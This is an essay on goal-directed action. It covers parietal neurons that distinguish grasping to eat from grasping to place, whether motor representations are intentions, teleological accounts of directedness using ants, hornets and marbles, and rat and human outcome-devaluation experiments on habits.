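F5 neurons can also distinguish similar movements that have different outcomes. A neuron that fires when the fingers close on an object typically doesn't fire when they make much the same movement during scratching. Fogassi, Ferrari and colleagues (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, looked for a similar difference in the inferior parietal lobule, further back in the brain. A monkey started with its hand in a fixed position, then reached for something on a table and grasped it. Sometimes it grasped food, brought it to its mouth and ate it. At other times it put what it had grasped into a container, either beside the target or near the monkey's mouth. When the container was near its mouth, the monkey's arm ended up in roughly the same place whether it was eating or placing.

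The comparison covered only the grasp, before the monkey did anything else with the object. Most of the neurons that fired during grasping fired markedly more strongly in one condition than in the other, some when the monkey was about to eat and others when it was about to place the object. The rest showed no difference. Chersi, Ferrari and Fogassi (2011), in *Neuronal Chains for Actions in the Parietal Lobe*, add that the difference disappeared during the first grasp when the monkey didn't yet have enough cues to decide between eating and placing.

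Rozzi and Coudé report that the difference in the neurons' responses is not explained by the food, the monkey's eagerness, the way it reached or the force of its grip. The movements may still not be exactly alike. *On the Evolution of Handedness* discusses how people and animals move differently when they grasp to eat than when they grasp to place, and suggests that differences in the neurons involved may be the cause. If so, this fits the idea that what the animal is going to do next helps to shape its grasp.

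### From information to guidance

These recordings show that motor processes carry information about outcomes, but representing an outcome takes more than that. Butterfill and Sinigaglia follow Fred Dretske in requiring that the information also guide what happens next. The mud on a walker's boots carries information about where she has been, but it doesn't guide her steps, so it doesn't represent those places.

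On one view, information about outcomes guides both the planning and the monitoring of movements. To pick up a mug, a hand has to avoid obstacles and arrive at a speed that suits the mug's weight and fragility. While it moves, the motor system predicts what the hand is about to do, compares this with sensory feedback, and corrects for any difference. The human hand alone can move in over 20 independent ways, so planning and predicting everything joint by joint would be very laborious. Representing the outcome would simplify both tasks.

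This argument shows that such representations would be useful, not that they exist. Rozzi and Coudé describe more direct evidence that the activity guides movement. When researchers temporarily disabled F5, or an area connected to it, monkeys no longer shaped their hands properly while reaching for an object. They could still grasp it correctly once they touched it, so their muscles were working. However, the experiments concern whole areas, so they don't show what each neuron contributes.

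It is also unclear which outcome a neuron represents if it fires only when the monkey grasps in order to eat. In Chersi and colleagues' computer model, one chain of neurons leads through reaching, shaping the hand and grasping to bringing food to the mouth. A separate chain, with its own grasping neurons, leads to placing. Activity in the prefrontal cortex starts one of the chains, and each group of neurons then prepares the next group to fire. So a grasping neuron in the eating chain could represent only grasping, and fire only when the monkey grasps in order to eat because of its place in the chain. Similarly, an instruction to turn left at the church can be part of the directions to a station without mentioning the station. The evidence that motor representations represent grasping is therefore stronger than the evidence that they represent eating, though Butterfill and Sinigaglia's argument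 depends only on the evidence for grasping.

If a motor representation represents grasping and coordinates movements in a way that normally leads to grasping, it fits the three-clause pattern Butterfill used for intentions, so it is a goal-state. But the monkeys might also have intended to grasp the food, and perhaps their motor representations were themselves intentions.

### Why a motor representation might not be an intention

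Butterfill and Sinigaglia's answer depends on the notion of a format. Shepherd (2018), in *Intelligent action guidance and the use of mixed representational formats*, describes a format as a system of representation with its own basic elements and rules for combining them. He borrows an example from Dretske. You can tell someone that a cup has coffee in it without telling them how much, but a photograph that shows the coffee will also show roughly how much there is, how dark it is and how big the cup is.

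The argument that motor representations are not intentions goes roughly as follows:

1. Intentions can be premises and conclusions of practical reasoning, which requires them to have a propositional format, like that of a sentence.
2. Motor representations have a different format, which is not propositional.
3. No process of reasoning or planning can combine representations in these two formats unless something translates between them.
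4. So motor representations are isolated from practical reasoning and can't be its premises or conclusions.
5. So no motor representation is an intention.

To support the claim about intentions, Butterfill and Sinigaglia point out that you can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which ones. A sentence can easily express this intention, but it is hard to see how a representation for controlling movement could.

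Butterfill and Sinigaglia's evidence about the format of motor representations comes from imagination. Someone standing at the edge of a pool can rehearse a dive in her mind, and this feels something like diving. The time it takes to rehearse moving an object depends on how long it would take to move it, and awkward movements are harder to rehearse. These limits needn't apply if you merely suppose that you are diving. You can suppose that your arms are ten metres long, but you can't easily rehearse reaching for something ten metres away. Butterfill and Sinigaglia explain this by saying that rehearsing an action uses the same format as performing it, whereas supposing uses a propositional one.

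Imagining that you move a ball may differ from imagining that you see it move only in what you imagine. Butterfill and Sinigaglia reply with experiments in which people see a picture of a rotated hand and say whether it is a left or a right hand. Most people make more mistakes when the hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt, but nothing similar happens with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, can do both tasks but don't make more mistakes with the awkward hand positions. Because both groups see the same pictures and answer the same questions, Butterfill and Sinigaglia think it unlikely that the groups represent different things. A critic could answer that the content does differ, because the patients represent each hand only as a shape, while other people also represent it as something they could move.

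*Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) describes an experiment by Logan and Crump that illustrates how motor representations are isolated from reasoning. They asked skilled typists, who averaged 68 words a minute, to type four-letter words. When the typists had to type only the letters they would normally type with one hand, they became much slower and less accurate. They could decide to type a word and type it fluently, but they didn't know which hand typed which letters. Whatever controls their keystrokes contains information they can't easily use when deciding what to do.

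### How the hand finds the right lever

If intentions and motor representations can direct the same action, something has to make them agree. Butterfill and Sinigaglia ask you to imagine that you are strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge you into freezing water. There is a lever to your right and a button to your left. You decide to pull the lever, and your hand moves to it and closes round it. It can't be just luck that your motor representations concern the object you decided on. The interface problem is to explain why the intention and the motor representations specify matching outcomes, even though they have different formats.

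The outcomes can match without being identical. For example, grasping the lever matches pulling it because, in this situation, grasping is part of pulling.

Perhaps the same thing causes both states. The sight of the lever might cause you to intend to pull it and also prepare your hand to grasp it. But you could see the button too, and you chose the lever by thinking about which was more likely to save you. Another possibility is that something translates intentions into motor representations. Butterfill and Sinigaglia don't rule this out, but they object that nobody knows how such a translation would work, or even how to study it.

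Their own solution, which avoids translation, relies on their suggestion that an intention can defer to a motor representation, as the cook's intention may do when she grips her frying pan. For example, a surgeon might rehearse in her mind different ways of grasping a delicate structure with tweezers, find one that works and think "Do that!" The motor representation involved in the rehearsal determines which way of grasping her thought is about. If she then intends to do *that*, her intention must match the motor representation, because the motor representation supplies part of the intention's content.

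Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the surgeon's thought needn't be about something she imagines intending. They compare imagining using a tool to grasp an object with imagining using one to release it. Suppose that your hand would make the same movement in both cases because the tool works differently in each, and that you don't imagine intending either outcome. The two exercises still differ, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia think motor representations explain the difference. They don't require you to rehearse an action afresh every time someone acts. Once you have acquired the concept through experience of grasping, you can keep using it, and it needn't involve a word like "that".

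Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie object that this solution relies on the translation it is supposed to avoid. The surgeon has to select the right motor representation before she can think "Do that!", and they ask how she could do that without already having some way of connecting motor representations with what she intends. The objection has more force when you reach for the lever than when the surgeon rehearses. She can try things until one seems to work, but you don't rehearse several movements and choose among them.

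They suggest instead that people have "executable" concepts for the actions they can perform. To have such a concept of grasping, you need a motor schema, which stores the general form of grasping and leaves details such as direction and force to be filled in. An intention to grasp the lever contains the concept, and the concept brings in the schema. Shepherd replies that this only moves the problem to how the concept and the schema connect, since the concept has to be available for reasoning while the schema seems to have a motor format. Something must also select the details and put them into a form the motor system can use.

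Shepherd thinks we should study translation rather than try to avoid it. He also rejects the assumption that every intention is propositional. On his view, an intention can have a propositional format or a motor one, and an intention to act now sometimes has both. If so, some of the states that guide a grasp may be intentions in a motor format. The example of the seven bridges is compatible with this, because it shows only that *some* intentions are propositional.

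Shepherd supports his view with experiments on reaching. In one by Mazzoni and Krakauer, people who couldn't see their own hand moved a stylus towards a target on a screen. The screen showed only the outcome of each movement, rotated away from where their hand had gone. When the experimenters explained the rotation, people immediately corrected their aim. Then they began to drift off target, although they still knew what to do, because their motor systems went on adapting to what they saw. In a later experiment with 320 trials instead of 80, people learned to counteract the drift. Shepherd argues that they were overriding their motor representations rather than deferring to them.

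This shows that deference can't fully explain how the two kinds of state work together. It may not refute Butterfill and Sinigaglia, because an intention could defer to a motor representation for what counts as *reaching* without deferring to it about where to reach. If Shepherd is right about the formats of intentions, the evidence from grasping shows that people can aim at outcomes they haven't reasoned about, but not that they can do so without any intention.

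### Ants and other agents without known goal-states

The study of ants gives a different reason for separating goals from intentions. Leaf-cutter ants chew plant material, mix it with their droppings and add threads of the fungus they farm. Biologists describe these actions as directed at feeding the fungus and helping it grow, and others as directed at protecting it from disease. Butterfill and Sinigaglia point out that biologists discovered most of these goals without knowing much about what makes the ants' actions directed at them.

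Knowing an action's goal can help researchers find the mechanism behind it. Because biologists knew that certain actions of portid spiders were directed at hunting, they could discover that the spiders use information about a route to their prey after they can no longer get it from their surroundings. This suggests that the spiders may represent the route. The biologists did not need to find a representation before they could say that the spiders were hunting.

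So it would be useful to have an account of directedness that doesn't mention any particular state. Here are three:

- Jonathan Bennett, who also raised the closeness problem about Terror Bomber, suggested in 1976 that an action is directed at an outcome if the agent does it because she is "so structured and situated" as to do things that make the outcome more probable.
- The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the same year that an agent does something for the sake of an outcome if doing it tends to bring the outcome about, and the agent does it *because* it tends to do so.
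- On Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account of 2022, an action is directed at an outcome if some state, structure or situation helps to coordinate the agent's actions in a way that would normally facilitate the outcome.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia build on Bennett's idea that an agent's environment and history can help direct what she does. The factor that coordinates her action may be an intention, but it may also be a habit, a biological function or a combination of factors. They call their account theoretically modest because it leaves open what directs any particular action.

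Accounts of goal-directed action that don't require an intention may fail to distinguish goals from regular side effects. When ants cut leaves to feed their fungus, they also strip branches. Their structure and situation lead them to do things that make bare branches more probable, and whatever coordinates their cutting normally produces bare branches as well. So neither Bennett's account nor Butterfill and Sinigaglia's clearly excludes stripping branches as a goal. An account that appeals to intentions avoids this difficulty, because an intention to feed the fungus represents feeding it and not stripping the branches. An account that doesn't require a representation needs another way to pick out the goal.

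Wright's "because" can distinguish an action's goal from its other effects. If ants cut leaves today because colonies that fed their fungus in the past left more descendants, then the tendency of leaf-cutting to feed the fungus explains why ants do it, but its tendency to strip branches doesn't. Butterfill and Sinigaglia could draw the same distinction by taking coordination to include adjustment. If the ants would change what they gather when the fungus does badly, but would do nothing extra to make a branch bare, then their actions are coordinated around feeding the fungus.

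#### A mousehole without a mouse

In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised a difficulty for defining goal-directed behaviour by its relation to the thing the animal is after, since that thing may not exist. A cat can crouch at a mousehole in order to catch a mouse even when the hole is empty, and crouching there then makes it no more likely to catch one from that hole. So Bennett's account has to be about the sort of thing the cat does, not what it achieves this time. Wright's word "tends" and Butterfill and Sinigaglia's "normally" likewise make their accounts about sorts of action rather than single cases.

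But we then need to know which occasions to consider, as we did with Martin's useless cough drops. If the cat has lived all its life in a house without mice, its crouching has never led to a mouse, though crouching at mouseholes has often worked for other cats, including its ancestors. Natural selection explains why those occasions matter, but it would help less with a habit that only this cat has.

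#### The hornet in the woodshed

Wright gave a parallel account of functions. Roughly, a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Christopher Boorse published counterexamples in 1976. In one, a hornet buzzing in a woodshed frightens a farmer so much that he never goes in to kill it, so the buzzing continues because it keeps him out. In another, a man's obesity stops him exercising, and he remains obese because he doesn't exercise. It would be odd to say that the function of his obesity is to prevent exercise.

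The hornet is also a problem for Wright's account of behaviour, which seems to imply that the hornet buzzes in order to keep the farmer out, although it may just be flying about. Wright could reply that the farmer's fear explains only why the hornet is still alive to buzz, not why it buzzes. But this reply needs care, because natural selection also works through which animals survive. The difference may be that selection explains why hornets have the tendencies they do, while the farmer's fear explains only why this hornet is left alone.

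Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account, which requires coordination, handles the hornet more easily than Wright's. The farmer's fear allows the buzzing to continue but doesn't coordinate it. The hornet wouldn't buzz more loudly if he became braver, or stop if he moved away. Wright's account does better with the bare branches. On an account that combined the two, the actions would be coordinated as they are because coordinating them that way tends to produce the outcome.

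#### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if you push it away. The bowl's shape is a situation that guides the marble's movements and normally facilitates its reaching the bottom. Butterfill and Sinigaglia can reply that their account is about *actions*, and that rolling isn't one. This is fair, since they set out to explain which outcomes an action is directed at. But it means their account can't also explain why what an ant does is an action and a marble's rolling isn't.

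Wright's account excludes the marble without assuming that it isn't an agent. The marble rolls because of the slope, not because rolling tends to take it to the bottom. If there were a dent halfway down, the marble might stop there, and nothing would make it take another route to the bottom.

Another approach is to ask what a system would do in different circumstances. Tugby (2024) notes that attempts to define goal-directedness in this way closely parallel attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility. A fragile glass packed in foam wouldn't break if you dropped it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a mouse on its way to some cheese might freeze in fright if you blocked its path. It wouldn't find another route, but it was still going to the cheese.

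Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as a kind of attractor, a condition towards which a system tends. But they connect an organism's goals, through a network of means and ends, to the way it keeps itself going. This excludes cases like the marble, which does nothing to maintain itself.

### Goals and mistakes

A marble that stops in a dent hasn't made a mistake. In *Biological Mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues use the capacity to make mistakes to distinguish organisms from the things physicists study, such as atoms and inorganic molecules. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into an account of goal-directedness, in which goal-directed actions are subject to standards. An action can be accurate or inaccurate, too early or too late, and effective or ineffective.

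Like Butterfill and Sinigaglia, Hill and colleagues want to describe goal-directedness without deciding what explains it. The biologist Ernst Mayr had held that goal-directed behaviour requires a genetic programme. But some birds learn their songs while others inherit them, and it would be a mistake to decide by definition that only one group is goal-directed. Hill and colleagues have the same objection to requiring states that resemble beliefs or desires.

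Blood clotting is one of Hill and colleagues' main examples. Its goal is to prevent life-threatening blood loss, but a clot may form too late, grow too large or form where there is no injury. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, detect injuries indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that is exposed when a blood vessel is injured. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. If a fatty plaque in an artery exposes platelets to the same sequence, they may start a clot that blocks the artery.

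Animals also rely on markers when they stop eating. The goal of eating is to supply the body's tissues with nutrients, but food can take hours to reach them. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Animals stop earlier, partly because their stomachs have stretched.

Markers help explain Scheffler's case of the cat crouching at an empty mousehole. If the hole still smells of mice, the cat may be responding to the smell, a marker that usually goes with a mouse. A cat that finds mice this way can make this kind of mistake. We don't have to suppose that its crouching is related to a mouse that isn't there.

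The account is less helpful in deciding which outcomes are goals. If the hornet's buzzing fails to keep the farmer out, whether the hornet has made a mistake depends on whether keeping him out was the goal. So we need to know the goal before we can identify the mistake. Hill and colleagues start with goals that few people would dispute, such as getting enough food, avoiding predators and keeping warm, and they accept that not every goal contributes to survival. But when it is unclear what an animal is aiming at, knowing that it can make mistakes won't settle the question.

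Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Biological mistake theory and the question of function*, consider the related objection that mistakes may be merely malfunctions, in which case a theory of mistakes would need a theory of functions. The clot on the plaque suggests that mistakes and malfunctions can differ. A misleading marker has set off the platelets there, but they may be working exactly as they do in a wound. A platelet that couldn't respond to the marker would be malfunctioning. Even so, we can call this clot a mistake only if we know what clotting is for.

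It is also doubtful whether clotting is something anyone does. When Lucina cuts her finger, her blood clots, but she doesn't clot it. Hill and colleagues deliberately use a broad notion of action that covers what parts of organisms do, to look for what clotting has in common with building a nest. Someone who reserves "action" for what whole agents do can still accept their account of clotting as one of a goal-directed process.

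Hill and colleagues become less neutral about inner states when they discuss nests. A bird has to finish its nest before it can find out whether the nest will protect any chicks, so they think it must build towards an internal standard. If that standard determines when the nest is right, it seems close to a goal-state. But the bird might instead follow simple rules, adding sticks in response to the part of the nest in front of it, as they mention earlier in the paper. If so, the standard we use to judge the nest need not be inside the bird.

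### Two kinds of purposive action

The differences between ants and people might mean that no single account fits both. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) argues that there are two kinds of purposive action, which need different explanations. Some actions happen partly because the agent is aware of reasons for doing them. Others are reasonable ways of achieving the agent's purpose, but she isn't led to do them by seeing why they are reasonable. He calls the second kind "information-based but unreflective".

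People perform both kinds. Suppose you start running when you see the last bus about to leave. You might catch it before it goes, or the driver might see you and wait. Either would be a good reason to run, but you may not have thought about which was yours. In another of his examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for but not why it should work. Once she works that out, she continues, partly because she now sees that it makes sense.

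Butterfill reaches this distinction through a dispute about what makes something an agent's reason. Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. The lilies might cheer her up because she likes lilies, or because she appreciates any flowers. A philosopher whom Butterfill calls the Mentalist thinks the contents of Ashwin's mind determine which of these is his reason. The Teleologist thinks it depends on how the action normally succeeds. On a simplified version of Ruth Millikan's theory, for example, Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if buying people lilies has cheered them up in the past because they liked lilies, and if that success explains why he is buying them now.

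The Mentalist and the Teleologist may agree about Ashwin's reason in every case and still disagree about what makes it his reason. Butterfill suggests that each is right about one kind of action. He thinks the Mentalist's account applies only to agents who are aware of their reasons *as* reasons, because a belief can cause an action without giving the agent a reason for it. For example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him, and he shows her favouritism because he believes she is rich. He can't help doing this, even though he also believes that favouritism doesn't impress rich people, so her wealth isn't his reason for favouring her.

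A Mentalist may reply that unreflective behaviour isn't really purposive. Butterfill answers with the example of a rat that presses a lever to get sugar solution. He argues from experiments that the pressing is purposive, and it seems unlikely that rats think about their reasons. A Mentalist could instead accept that the rat acts purposively, and suggest that perhaps its information about the lever only has to cause the pressing in the right way. Butterfill replies that the explanation would then come from the way the pressing is caused, and that a Teleologist could appeal to this too.

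Butterfill's example against the Teleologist is Tom, who is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her. Tom overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action is purposive, and it is irrational because he knows a reason against it. Butterfill argues that on the Teleologist's account, an agent's reasons are conditions under which the action would normally succeed, so they can only favour it. The fact that Ayesha will be unimpressed isn't such a condition, so the Teleologist can't use it to explain why Tom is irrational and not merely mistaken.

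A Teleologist could answer that Tom overtakes because daring displays have often impressed people, which would explain what he is trying to do. Tom is irrational because he acts against what he knows, and the Teleologist could explain that separately. Butterfill would object that this leaves out the standard by which Tom judges what he should do. But a theory of what an action is directed at may not need to include that standard.

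Someone who wants a single account of directedness can go further and accept Butterfill's distinction completely. His Mentalist and his Teleologist both start from Ashwin's intention to cheer Sarah up. They disagree about why buying lilies is a reasonable way to do it, not about what makes cheering her up the goal. So an action could be reasonable in two ways but directed at an outcome in only one. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's 2022 account would allow this, since awareness of reasons might help coordinate one person's actions and play no part in coordinating another's. Ayesha's kisses are directed at consoling Tom both before and after she works out why they should console him.

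## Testing whether an action depends on wanting its outcome

In Butterfill's example, a rat presses a lever and gets sugar solution. The rat may press because it expects the solution and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing, which sugar has followed in the past. The behavior looks the same in both cases, and an account of directedness that doesn't mention the agent's states may identify getting sugar as the goal of both. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used experiments to tell the two cases apart.

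### How little machinery can look purposive

Watching the rat for longer wouldn't help much, as Valentino Braitenberg's thought experiments about simple vehicles suggest. One such vehicle has a light sensor and a motorised wheel on each side. Each sensor is wired to the wheel on the opposite side, and the more light it receives, the faster that wheel turns. If there is a lamp ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. It speeds up as it gets closer, and changes course if someone moves the lamp. An onlooker might well say it is attacking. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on the same side instead, the vehicle veers away and slows down in the dark, as though it were afraid of the light.

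Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, argues that such vehicles show that behaviour can look goal-directed without any desire, prediction or intention behind it. People readily attribute such states. In a study by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as characters with motives. Hommel concludes that it is an empirical question whether anything in an agent's head corresponds to the state we attribute to it.

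Suppose hitting a lamp damages the vehicle. If its wiring survived, the vehicle would still drive at the next lamp, because it does not represent what happens at a lamp or whether that outcome is worth having. An agent that represented both could stop going to lamps once it learned that hitting them caused damage.

### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. Butterfill's slides *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quote a later definition by Dickinson, under which an action is goal-directed if it results from the interaction of two representations, one of the action as causing the outcome and one of the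 outcome's current value. The interaction must also make the action rational.

These are the familiar means-end belief and desire, or something like them. Dickinson's "goal-directed" is narrower than "directed at a goal" because, by his definition, a goal-directed action involves goal-states.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend the demand for evidence against the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, who thought it took too little account of animals' evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson reply that unless some behaviour could count against an explanation by beliefs and desires, we might end up using beliefs and desires to explain why sunflowers turn towards the sun. Showing that the behaviour suits the animal's circumstances is not enough, because natural selection can make behaviour look rational in an animal's usual surroundings even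 if beliefs and desires don't produce it. The experimenter has to change those surroundings so that a rational animal and a merely well-adapted one would behave differently.

### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. It has three steps:

1. **Training.** A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by making the rat ill after eating it.
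3. **Test.** The rat can press the lever again, but no food comes.

If the rat presses because it wants the food, it should now press less. Suppose instead that training has only strengthened a link between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and the response of pressing. The second step doesn't weaken that link, because the rat isn't pressing at the time. The rat should therefore press as much as before, even though it no longer wants the food.

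The rat is tested without food because food would give it something new to learn. If pressing the lever produced a pellet that now disgusted the rat, the bad experience could weaken the link between the lever and pressing. The rat would gradually press less, and we couldn't tell whether this was because it no longer wanted the food. Without food, the rat can respond to the change in value only by combining what it learned in training, that pressing produces food, with what it has learned since, that the food is bad. Any rat will eventually stop pressing if no food comes, so the experimenter has to compare these rats with a group that is also tested without food but still wants it.

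*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported two such experiments. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and also received another food that didn't depend on pressing. The experimenters then put some rats off the food they had worked for by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They put other rats off the free food instead. If illness simply made rats less active or less keen on eating, both groups should have pressed less. In the test, the rats put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

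The rats didn't stop pressing altogether, though. Butterfill presents this as a puzzle in the slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*. If pressing is a habit, devaluation shouldn't affect it, and if it depends on wanting the food, rats that no longer want the food shouldn't press at all. He and Dickinson resolve the puzzle by distinguishing actions from the processes that produce them. A goal-directed process and a habitual one can both influence the same action, and devaluation removes the influence of only the first. So "Does the rat press because it wants the food?" may have no yes-or-no answer. The experiment shows that wanting the food affects how much the rat presses, and that something else probably does too.

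A rat may have a desire and still fail the test, because the experimenter may have failed to change what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson report that making hungry rats thirsty changes how much they want sucrose solution, and so how much they press for it, only if they have already had a chance to try sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Bernard Balleine found something similar in 1992, when he trained rats that were full to press for a new food and then tested them when they were hungry. Their hunger made no detectable difference unless they had eaten this food while hungry before. A rat seems to learn what a food is worth in a given state by eating it in that state, and doesn't automatically want whatever would meet its present need.

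### Giving the food away

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. The experimenter keeps the food as attractive as before but changes whether pressing makes a difference to getting it.

Divide a session into 200 short periods, and suppose that the rat presses in half of them. During training, food arrives in a fifth of the periods with a press and in none of the others. In the usual notation, P(food | press) = 0.2 and P(food | no press) = 0. The experimenter then starts giving free food in a fifth of the periods without a press. Some researchers go further and use an omission schedule, on which pressing prevents food that would otherwise have come. The last two columns of the table show how much food the rat could expect if it always pressed or never did:

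| | Chance of food with a press | Chance without | Difference | Pellets if it always presses | Pellets if it never presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 40 | 0 |
| Free food | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 40 |

Animals in such experiments press a lever less once food also comes without pressing, according to the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. This suggests that they keep track of the relation between what they do and what they get. A rat that knows what its pressing does has no reason to press when food is free, whereas a link between the lever and pressing should stay as strong as ever, because food still follows a press as often as it did before.

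Free food might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy eating. To rule this out, an experimenter can train a rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then give away only the food earned by pressing. If the rat is merely full or busy, it should do less of both, but if it has learned which food each action produces, it should press less and keep pulling the chain.

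Heyes and Dickinson use an omission schedule to show how behavior can fail this test. A pigeon had learned that a small visual stimulus signals food, and it pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to pecking and lost the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

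Allen and Bekoff suggested that animals may persist on such schedules because they still believe that approaching food is the way to get it. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl, although this was the wrong way to reach it, still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which may have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this explanation doesn't fit the timing of the pigeon's pecking. If the pigeon believed that pecking produces food, getting food without pecking should weaken that belief, but getting food this way made the pigeon start pecking again.

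This argument depends on the cycle, because persistence alone would be weaker evidence. An animal that has earned food by pressing hundreds of times has good evidence that pressing works, and a few contrary experiences needn't change its mind.

### Practice and habit

William James noticed that people sometimes take out their own latchkey at a friend's front door. They don't want to unlock the friend's door and don't believe that their key would do it. Psychologists who study learning call such a response a habit when a stimulus-response link controls it, regardless of the outcome's current value.

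In 1982 Adams found that practice could produce habits in this sense. He let some rats press for food 100 times and others 500 times, and then devalued the food. In the test without food, the rats with less training pressed less than rats whose food was still good, while the rats with more training pressed as much as rats whose food was still good.

Practice doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, found the opposite, so the number of presses alone can't explain it. Dickinson suggested that it also matters whether the animal keeps experiencing the difference its action makes. To learn that P(food | press) is higher than P(food | no press), a rat has to spend some time not pressing, and a rat that presses quickly and constantly rarely gets that experience.

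An experiment with preschool children, published by Klossek and others in 2011, supports this idea. The children could perform two actions, each of which played a different video clip. During training, one group could choose between the actions and the other had only one available at a time, but both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed the children one clip until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the group that had been free to choose preferred the action that played the other clip, while the other group performed both actions equally. Wanting a clip therefore guided the first group's actions more than the second's, despite their equal practice.

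An overtrained rat's pressing may still be directed at getting food, although it no longer depends on wanting food. The rat has the habit because pressing used to produce food, so on Larry Wright's account it may still be pressing for the sake of food. A failed devaluation test shows that the pressing has no goal only if an action's goal must come from a current desire.

### The search for habits in people

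In 2009, Tricomi and others reported that practice had turned adults' goal-directed actions into habits. Patterns on a screen told participants which key to press for M&Ms and which for Fritos, a brand of corn chips. One group trained for a single session, and another for six sessions over three days. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they were full and were tested when the keys no longer earned food. Those with more training were more likely to keep pressing the key for the snack they had just eaten.

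Other laboratories have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to produce habits experimentally. Some of the experiments used a different task, in which the experimenters told participants that certain outcomes had lost their value. Extra training didn't make people less sensitive to this change in value. De Wit and colleagues wondered whether being told this made people stop and think, which could have overridden any habit, so they also tried Tricomi's procedure with real snacks, but again failed to produce habits.

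Pool et al. and Gera et al. also failed to find an effect of training. They suggested that most people form the habit so quickly that even the short training is enough, so more training could add nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues instead that many of these "habits" were attempts to get something people still wanted. Someone who presses for M&Ms because she would still like some hasn't formed a habit. Experimenters can't force people to eat a snack until they are sick of it, and people may be embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for.

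The 2026 study replaced the snacks with money to avoid these problems, and again found that the length of training had no effect. Both explanations predict this result. But when the outcome really has become worthless to people, both groups should keep pressing if the habit formed early, and stop if the earlier procedures were at fault.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the relation between response and reward instead of the reward's value. They used the stricter version of the test, in which responding prevents the reward, and didn't find the expected change either.

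Laboratory tasks might miss habits that people form over months at home. Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018), in *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, gave people a coloured cover for their house key and swapped it several weeks later for one that had been on a different key. Someone in the habit of reaching for a certain cover might then pick the wrong key, much as James's visitor does. But *What is habit* (2024), a review of how habits might help to change behaviour, cites this study among others in concluding that habits that persist against people's goals don't reliably appear in real-world research either.

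The tests are harder to interpret in people than in rats, so it would be rash to infer that people have no such habits. Participants usually press keys because someone has asked them to. On Hommel's theory, an action is a compromise among several criteria, which can include both hunger and aims set by the experimenter. A participant who is sick of chocolate may still want to do what she thinks the task requires, so devaluing the chocolate removes only one of her reasons for pressing. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related doubt about earlier studies by de Wit and others that seemed to show habits. When researchers tested the participants' knowledge in other ways, they consistently found that participants knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have guided their responses.

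The evidence that wanting an outcome can guide an action is much stronger than the evidence that practice makes people's actions independent of what they want. Repetition alone doesn't show that a person's behaviour is "just habit".

### Can an association pass both tests?

Rats that pass both tests may still not have beliefs and desires. A simple association between pressing and food, rather than between the lever and pressing, could produce the same results.

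Suppose that after training, thinking of food tends to activate pressing. The box reminds the rat of food, so the rat presses. Once the food has made it ill, being reminded of food no longer activates pressing, so the rat presses less. If food often comes without pressing, the association between food and pressing weakens, and the rat also presses less. The rat has passed both tests, apparently without representing that pressing *causes* food or drawing any conclusion about what to do.

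Ideomotor theory, which goes back to the nineteenth century, explains human action through associations of this kind. Marien, Aarts and Custers (2013) explain in *Adaptive control of human action* that people notice what follows their movements and come to associate the two. The association works in both directions, so later thinking of the effect activates the movement that produces it. If a child has often pressed a switch and seen the light go on, thinking of the light can lead the child to press the switch.

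Hommel describes several kinds of evidence for this. People start a movement faster when they expect its effect to resemble the movement, for example when pressing a key on the left makes something appear on the left. When their movements regularly make pictures of faces appear, brain areas that respond to faces become active before they move. He accepts that this activity might be a by-product that doesn't help cause the movement. But it shows that people represent what their actions will bring about, which a Braitenberg vehicle doesn't.

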